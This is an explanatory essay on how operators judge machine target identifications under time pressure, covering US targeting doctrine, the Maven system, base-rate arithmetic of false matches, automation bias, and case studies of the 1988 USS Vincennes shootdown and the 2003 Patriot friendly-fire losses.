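# Human judgement against machine target identification when time is short

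## How targets are identified and what it means to override a machine

Suppose software in a military operations room compares a man in camera footage with a list of wanted fighters and reports a match with a score of 0.9. The operator doubts that the match is correct, and a superior wants a yes or no within four minutes.

A classifier is software that sorts people or objects into categories in this way, and a match is its output that someone or something fits a wanted identity or category. An override is an operator's decision against the output. An override that stops an attack is a veto, but an override can also start an attack that the output did not support. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves approval to a person. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is Palantir. US forces used it to help strike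 more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

The operator has four minutes in the middle of a longer procedure, and much depends on who else looks at the target before and after.

### From detection to attack

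US forces follow the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for all the services. Some details of that edition may be out of date. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that makes room for more AI in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Air Force revised its own targeting doctrine soon afterwards and added requirements on limiting civilian harm.

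Detection is the first step. Sensors pick up something of possible interest, and this is usually the stage that uses a classifier. In Maven, computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and mark possible targets on the user's screen with a yellow box. CSIS notes that analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, and the interface makes the check quick. A person who rejects a label at this point stops the process with little disruption. Staff can discard the detection, keep watching it, or enter it on the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals and schools.

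Next, staff fix the target's location and seek positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the proposed target is lawful. The evidence can include visual recognition, electronic emissions and friend-or-foe transponders. It may also include a classifier's label, but if that label prompted the analyst to look, it is easy to mistakenly count it again as confirmation of what the analyst sees. In this step staff also estimate the target's "window of vulnerability", the time during which an attack is possible, which determines how quickly the later steps must be done.

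Vetting is a further check by intelligence agencies on what a target is and does. It is optional, and a commander asks for it when the risk of mistaking the target's function is high or when a place may serve both civilian and military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue against vetting every target because that would take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander, who may attack a target even after they have raised doubts about it.

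Legal review is part of what the doctrine calls validation. For planned targets, a board checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war, including its rule on what to do when doubt remains. For targets that turn up too late to be planned, operations staff make the check on the spot. Military lawyers advise, but they judge the target as others have described it, so a careful legal review can still end in approval if the description rests on a wrong match.

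A commander or someone with delegated authority gives approval. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike, all in one interface. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Doctrine requires crews to keep checking the target during the attack, so a pilot who sees children in a courtyard can still break off. There are fewer chances to stop a missile that is already flying towards a set of coordinates.

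Several people can formally stop an attack, but in practice the steps may happen almost at once. Where a single aircraft can detect, identify and strike, the doctrine accepts "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process", and the only people who could object may be the crew and one officer on the radio.

### What a score means

A classifier scores how well each person or object it examines fits a category. Someone chooses a threshold, and every score above it counts as a match. An incorrect match is called a false positive. The number of false positives depends on the software, the threshold and the base rate, which is the share of true targets among the people or objects examined.

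In an invented example, a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are true targets, a base rate of 3%. It correctly matches 90% of the true targets, or 27,000 people, and misses the other 3,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 970,000 people who are not targets, producing 9,700 false positives. About 74% of the 36,700 matches are therefore correct. Roughly one in four identifies the wrong person, despite the 1% error rate, because that rate applies to a group more than thirty times as large as the group of true targets.

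The share of matches that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of true targets that the system catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The table shows variations of the invented example.

| Invented setting, 1,000,000 people | True targets | Correct matches | False positives | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
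| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
| Lower threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 3% | 30,000 | 28,500 | 29,100 | 49% |
| Higher threshold: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 30,000 | 21,000 | 1,940 | 92% |
| Original threshold, rarer targets | 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,970 | 21% |

A commander who runs short of targets can get more by lowering the threshold. In the second row, this adds 20,900 names to the list, of which only 1,500 are true targets. The last row uses the same software and threshold in a population with a tenth as many fighters, and about four in five matches are wrong. An operator who has learned to trust the system in one district could trust it just as much in another where far more of its matches are wrong.

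These percentages describe whole lists. The score beside a single face is a different number, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such matches are correct. To find out, someone has to collect many matches with that score, in conditions like those of actual use, and count how many were correct.

In 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. Testers then switched to a sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly above, and the program had to find several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that accuracy fell to about 25%, while the program's stated confidence was 90%. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would have expected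 10 errors in every 100 identifications but encountered about 75. Simpson blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

This was one general's account of one experimental program, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But a program's confidence still comes from its training data, and it can stay high after the angle, the sensor or the weather has changed. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show a similar sensitivity to conditions. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, recalled both sets of numbers after the strike on a school in Minab. They too are old, and CSIS describes Maven's performance as dramatically better since 2024 but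 gives no newer accuracy figure.

### The four outcomes of a disagreement

When an operator doubts a match, there are four possible outcomes, because the match is either right or wrong and the operator either stops the attack or lets it go on. To put numbers on these outcomes, suppose a reviewer in the invented example checks all 36,700 matches and rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones.

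| | Reviewer stops the attack | Reviewer lets it go on |
|---|---|---|
| Match is right | Wrong veto: 2,700 | Right acceptance: 24,300 |
| Match is wrong | Right veto: 4,850 | Wrong acceptance: 4,850 |

The review raises the share of correct matches on the list from 74% to about 83%, but it also removes 2,700 true targets. A reviewer who rejected a tenth of the correct matches and a tenth of the wrong ones would shorten the list but leave the share at 74%. So a human check helps to the extent that the person rejects wrong matches more often than correct ones, and including a person in the procedure does not guarantee that.

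Wrongly accepting a machine's target can kill someone who had no part in the war, while wrongly vetoing one leaves an enemy fighter alive or a launcher intact, and other people may die later as a result. Relatives, journalists or investigators may bring a wrong acceptance to light, but a correct veto often goes unconfirmed because nobody investigates the spared man again. Armies therefore have poor records of how often their operators' doubts are sound.

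Psychologists call it automation bias when a person follows a machine's wrong advice but could have known better, and algorithm aversion when a person rejects advice that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Whether the person could have known better matters when people assign blame. An operator with a blurred image and four minutes may have had no other evidence to weigh against the machine's score, so wrongly accepting it would be a mistake but not automation bias.

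More accurate software does not remove automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Users have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right, so they may be more likely to accept its rare false positives. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors tend to look plausible, which is one reason military guidance focuses more on automation bias than on aversion, though they think aversion could be just as harmful.

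### Where a doubt comes from

An operator who says "I don't think that's him" may have quite different grounds for it.

The operator may already know the target, for example from having spent a year in the district and bought bread from him. This familiarity comes from repeated earlier contact with a person or place, not from a few hours of watching video. It concerns this man in particular and may not have been available to the classifier, and the operator can combine it with the classifier's score under the ordinary rules of probability. It can also be wrong or out of date, for example if the man has since joined an armed group.

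Knowledge of the machine's weaknesses is another ground. An operator who had heard about the 2021 test would be right to distrust a match from an unfamiliar camera angle. This knowledge lowers confidence in a whole class of matches but doesn't show whether the one on the screen is wrong, so it makes sense to look for other evidence. Recognising a machine's weaknesses also takes some expertise. When the Air Force tried out AI-written attack plans, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle, such as a poor choice of sensor for the weather. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force programme chief, prefers narrow uses of AI for this reason. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess a system if they have a fair intuition of what its results should look like.

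An operator may also doubt the machine's identification without being able to say why. The doubt may come from long experience, or from fatigue or fear, and a superior can't tell which from the doubt alone. A record of how often this operator's unexplained doubts have proved right would help, but it is hard to build when nobody follows up the vetoes. More time would also help, since operators can sometimes find the reason for a doubt by looking again.

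### Who sets the deadline

Review time is the time a person has to check one proposed target before the deadline. Physics sets some deadlines, and commanders cannot extend them. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. Armed forces have operator-supervised weapons for such cases. These weapons select and engage targets without further input but allow an operator to override them, according to the definition reproduced in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. An operator who is still undecided when time runs out has in effect let such a weapon fire, whereas with a decision-support system no attack takes place unless a superior treats silence as consent.

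Other deadlines come from a superior, who may want a certain number of targets a day. If the operator takes ten minutes per target instead of four, the day's total falls, but the superior can change the number required. A fleeting target, such as a launcher that will drive off within the hour, falls between the two. The commander can't control when it leaves, but must judge whether losing it is worse than hitting the wrong vehicle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh the danger of not attacking against the risk to civilians.

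The pace in Iran was largely of the second kind. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Review time can't be calculated from that rate, because planners may have prepared many of those targets long before the war. The calculation is more useful for targets that turn up during the fighting. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an Air Force aim of 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty reviewers divided those targets among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses before Congress in September 2026 warned that human approval may not amount to control under such conditions.

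Commanders have reasons for wanting speed. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that a lot of intelligence went unused because there were too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, commanders could give analysts far more time for judgement, or they could keep the time per target the same and either process more targets or cut staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Each of the 20 therefore answered for roughly a hundred times as many targets, although many of the 2,000 had presumably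 moved data between systems and never judged a target.

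## USS Vincennes, 1988: a crew that went against its own data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The missiles hit about seven minutes after the first radar contact. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

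Investigators could reconstruct those minutes closely because the ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its data on tape. Aegis links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes and testimony differ on the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder code.

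### From take-off to impact

US warships had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, while Iran and Iraq attacked each other's shipping. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and revised rules of engagement then made clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. Intelligence staff also warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

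The cruiser Vincennes was already fighting when Flight 655 took off. Iranian gunboats had fired near its helicopter at 06:15 Greenwich time, and at 06:43 Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on them. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

The airliner took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The sailor in charge of identification checked the airline schedule but found no match for the late departure. The aircraft's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code, was sending 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

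At 06:48 the aircraft's track number changed. Vincennes had reported it to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The computers on Vincennes matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.

Radio warnings began at 06:49. A minute later the identification supervisor saw a second code, 1100 in Mode II, on a separate transponder readout. Mode II is a military mode, and US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens. In the same minute one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the operations room.

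At 06:51 Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander in Bahrain that an F-14 was closing and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link to check the identification. Around this time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

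When the aircraft was 20 miles away at 06:52, Rogers held his fire because the ship's sensors had picked up no fighter radar. Once it was about 15 miles away, he heard reports that it was descending and gaining speed. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 06:54:43, eight miles away, as it climbed through 13,500 feet inside its assigned air corridor.

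| Time and range (nautical miles) | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or later recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50, 34 miles | 6,160 feet; Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100, "F-14" |
| 06:52, 25 to 20 miles | Climbing from 8,400 to about 10,000 feet | Starting to descend |
| 06:53, 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, from one air controller; 11,000 feet, from another operator |
| 06:54, 12 miles | 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |
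| 06:54:22, 10 miles, missile launch | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, from one operator; 10,000 feet and falling, from another |

The right-hand column relies heavily on memory. The ship taped its radio channels, but the internal circuit that carried most of the altitude reports is not on Fogarty's list of recorded channels. Some of the memories may have formed after the launch. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

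### How the crew came to see a fighter

The Mode II code probably came from a real military aircraft. To query a transponder, the identification supervisor set a range gate, the range of distances from which the readout accepted replies. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship on the screen, but the gate stayed over the airfield. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked there could have answered. The supervisor then attributed its code to the airliner.

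The reports of descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air data to the senior officers. The coordinator's console showed the altitude rising. Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners mistook it for altitude, or that the coordinator may have confused the two figures on the display.

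Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old number, 4474, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but the number now belonged to a US Navy jet far away. Fogarty's time line partly supports this explanation. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft, and in the next minute an operator on Vincennes briefly selected that track, which was moving at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots in the crew's later account and well above any speed Aegis recorded for the Airbus. The time line does not show whether the jet was descending.

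Fogarty concluded that no "crossover" of track numbers occurred, which means that the data link never carried two aircraft as 4131 at once. That doesn't rule out a person using a track number that was three minutes out of date.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, explained the coordinator's error as "scenario fulfilment", an unconscious distortion of incoming information to fit a story that a person already believes. After the F-14 report, the coordinator had no doubt that a fighter was approaching and ignoring warnings. On their account, the coordinator misperceived the rising altitude because it no longer fitted that belief. The coordinator also worried that the gunfight was distracting the officers, so used every gap on the circuit to warn them again, and was shouting by the end. The term describes the pattern well, but nobody could test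 afterwards whether the distortion took place in perception, in speech or in memory.

The crew had reason to expect a fighter. Eleven Iranian F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas on 18 April, when US and Iranian forces last fought in these waters. In the month before the shooting, US ships challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But the base rate at the airfield favoured an airliner. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. The crew had to decide how much the gunfight changed those odds, and the false Mode II code seemed to settle the question.

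The airliner's silence also seemed to confirm the threat, though it was weak evidence because an airliner in that position was quite likely to stay silent. Vincennes sent five of its warnings on a military emergency channel and four on the civilian one. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the civilian channel, because a pilot climbing out of Bandar Abbas had to talk to two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

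The people between the radar and the captain did not each provide a separate check. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that view independently. The air-warfare adviser passed the report to Rogers without looking at the altitude on his own console. He testified, "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence had moved to the adviser's seat, and his inexperienced replacement was struggling with the console. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar because the replacement had not completed the authorisation.

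### What Aegis did and did not identify

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of how algorithm aversion can cause harm. The records do not support their claim that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this decision was left to human judgement.

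An operator who selected Flight 655 could read its number, position, course, speed and altitude, and any transponder codes the system had matched to it. The display also had an identity field, but the crew entered the identities there, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14. One rule in the ship's settings automatically marked unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, but the Airbus never came near those figures.

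The code 6760 did not identify the aircraft either, because every aircraft can send a Mode III code, and Iranian military aircraft had sent such codes and flown along civilian routes. The crew had to infer the kind of aircraft from the code, climb, corridor and schedule.

Kahn and colleagues are right that the recorded data fitted an airliner much better than an attacking fighter. But Aegis gave the crew no advice to reject, and several of them believed they were reporting what it showed. Even the false F-14 label began with a machine's transponder readout. The crew misread sensor data, so the case offers little evidence about algorithm aversion.

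### How far the displays share the blame

Rogers followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude as it changed. He usually left the small numerical display to operators who read it better than he did, so he relied on others to tell him the altitude. That display showed the current altitude but not its direction of change, so during the gun battle an operator had to remember the previous figure to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

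The large screen in front of the air-warfare adviser showed the air corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, a little over three miles from its centre, but Rogers counted that distance against the aircraft because the airliners he had seen kept to the centreline. Aegis could also reassign a track number to another aircraft within minutes, and the transponder gate did not follow the aircraft the operator had selected.

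General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put more weight on the adviser's failure to check. He wrote that a quick look at the console would have shown the altitude increasing. A single look would not have shown the trend, but it would have shown an altitude of about 12,000 feet, which was hard to reconcile with reports that the aircraft was diving at 7,800. The design made the mistake easy to make and also hard for the captain to notice, but the adviser had the correct figure within reach and more attention to spare for the aircraft than Rogers did.

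### What the Navy did afterwards

The crew's version reached the public first. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements with the findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. That speed fits the 445 knots Vincennes was still reporting on the afternoon of the shooting.

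In August the Pentagon admitted the error and cleared the captain and crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Crist had issued the adviser a letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder gate follow the selected aircraft. He also proposed flying some target drones like airliners, close to simulated enemies, in live missile exercises so that crews could practise telling them apart. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty advised against changing the rules of engagement, but Crist committed to correcting the local order to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

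The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe simulator tests in which experienced officers handled crowded and ambiguous air traffic. The officers confused similar track numbers and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes made the same kinds of error, but the officers in the simulator were not in danger, so fear can't be the whole explanation.

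The researchers also found that the officers matched events to patterns they already knew in 87% of the exchanges about what was happening, and built a new explanation in 12%. Matching is fast and usually works, but it can mislead when an airliner running late climbs away from a military airfield during a gunfight, because that resembles a familiar threat.

The programme built a prototype display that left decisions to the officers and made the existing data easier to use. It drew each aircraft's past path in height and distance, so officers did not have to remember it, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. A later version included an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Eight years after Crowe had asked for this trend to be displayed, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to infer it.

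Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with an early version of the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, they picked out more of the important aircraft early on, spent less time asking one another for data, and more often took timely defensive action against imminent threats. The test covered the whole package, so it can't show which feature helped. The results also don't include how often teams fired on harmless aircraft. Officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but its effect on them was not measured. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study training and decision support together in the programme's last phase.

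### Would the correct data have saved the airliner?

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Crowe was more doubtful, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy closing on the ship, and an attacker could have struck from 13,000 feet. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rogers's conduct partly supports Fogarty and Crist, because he had already held fire at 20 miles when one expected sign of a fighter was missing. A steady climb would have been another reason to wait, though he had little time left. The aircraft was covering more than six miles a minute, and he wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles because his missiles would be less effective at shorter range.

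People on USS Sides judged the same aircraft correctly. Two operators recalled taking it for a regular airline flight and reporting this, although the officer they reported to did not remember hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* puts Sides's recognition of the commercial code later, almost at the moment Vincennes fired. The frigate's captain, Commander Carlson, also decided that the aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gunfight. He didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had the better picture.

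The radar data on Vincennes were accurate, but the trained crew misjudged the target when they had only a few minutes, under fire, to decide whether to shoot. Patriot missile crews made the opposite error in 2003, when they accepted an incorrect machine classification.

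## Patriot missile crews, 2003: accepting a wrong classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its computer assigns each track to a category, and a small crew in a cabin oversees the launchers. One category is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. When the computer assigns a track to this category and the track moves towards the battery, the crew has reason to think they are the target.

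### How Patriot classified a track

The computer relied largely on how an object moved. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, and an anti-radiation missile dives towards the radar. An aircraft usually moves differently, but one starting its descent towards a nearby runway can briefly match a missile in speed, height and direction. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide.

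A friendly aircraft's transponder was meant to prevent such mistakes by answering the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1. There was also an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a correct reply in that mode is strong evidence of a friend because an enemy can't easily forge it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friend's transponder may be broken. Patriot's software nevertheless counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile.

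The crew's role depended on the operating mode. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system, later as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few chances to influence the engagement. An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

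Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. The Army first told units not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army was pleased with the system after the war and kept relying on the automatic mode.

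### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. A Patriot crew below was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. The missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

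The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Ground staff had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and cockpit warnings did not cover every such failure. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for returning with a dead transponder.

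The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could query aircraft only in Mode 4. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would not have saved this aircraft if the power failure had disabled its whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries.

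The Ministry of Defence also criticised the crew's training. The Army had taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

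After the Tornado shootdown, batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a newer type that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. The seeker had no ballistic missile to find, but an F/A-18 was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought the jet down and killed its pilot, Lieutenant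 Nathan White.

The crew that attacked the Tornado chose to fire at a real object that the system had misclassified. Nobody seems to have chosen to fire at the F/A-18. The standby arrangement had added a human decision, but the person who made it thought they were deciding something else, and an approval step gives little protection if the approver does not know what the machine will do next.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. He believes that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged the same trust in the system.

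### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also operated Patriot largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

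By the Board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. But because real targets were so rare, two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The record was worse for targets classified as anti-radiation missiles, because the only one engaged in the Board's summary was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

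In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly been tracking the fighter.

The Board recommended repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for operators. Hawley, who led the Army's study of the crews, is less confident that operators can use such control well. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a system that almost never requires them to act. When something does go wrong, they first have to work out what is happening, which can take all the time they have.

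Experience would help crews question a classification, but after 1991 the Army put less experienced soldiers in the cabins and trained them less. It tested them on set drills, which prepare crews poorly for a track that behaves oddly. Personnel rules moved soldiers on before they became really proficient. Hawley concludes that a system is in effect fully automatic if its crew is not trained well enough to question it, whatever the formal rules on human control.

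Hawley had made much the same argument in 1992, in a draft that later became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the draft had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an interest in having been right, but the draft predates the accidents, and the British inquiry made the same criticism of the training.

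*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot losses, one of its four cases, to the way the armed forces develop and buy software, and Hawley partly agrees. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most realistic testing with crews to the end, when a redesign costs too much. On this view, better operators would still have been given criteria for identifying missiles that a landing jet could meet.

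### What an operator would have needed to know

The most useful fact for anyone in the Tornado battery's cabin who wanted to reject the anti-radiation missile classification was that a coalition aircraft was due on that path. It would also have helped to know whether any Iraqi aircraft was in the air, since aircraft usually launch these missiles. The crew needed a view of the wider airspace to know either of these things, but the equipment for that had not arrived. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

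Before the war, the Army could have taught crews two more general facts, that the criteria for classifying a track as a missile were loose and that Mode 4 often failed. Exercises had already exposed the transponder problem. A crew that knew both facts would have had less confidence in the missile classification and in the lack of a Mode 4 reply, though still no proof that this track was harmless. That doubt would have been a reason to hold fire for some seconds and watch the flight path, and the inquiry judged that a delay would probably have been enough.

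The crew had little information to weigh against the wrong classification they accepted, so the case is a poor example of automation bias. More of the fault lay with those who had trained the crew to trust the system's classifications and sent them to war without their communications equipment.

The tactical director on 2 April did not know what mode the batteries were in. The battery crews presumably knew their own settings, but could not tell that the director only wanted them to prepare. Either side could have cleared this up with one question.

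### The cost of waiting

If the track on 23 March had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might have died waiting for it to turn. The inquiry could find that delay would have helped only because it knew the track was a Tornado, which the crew could not have known.

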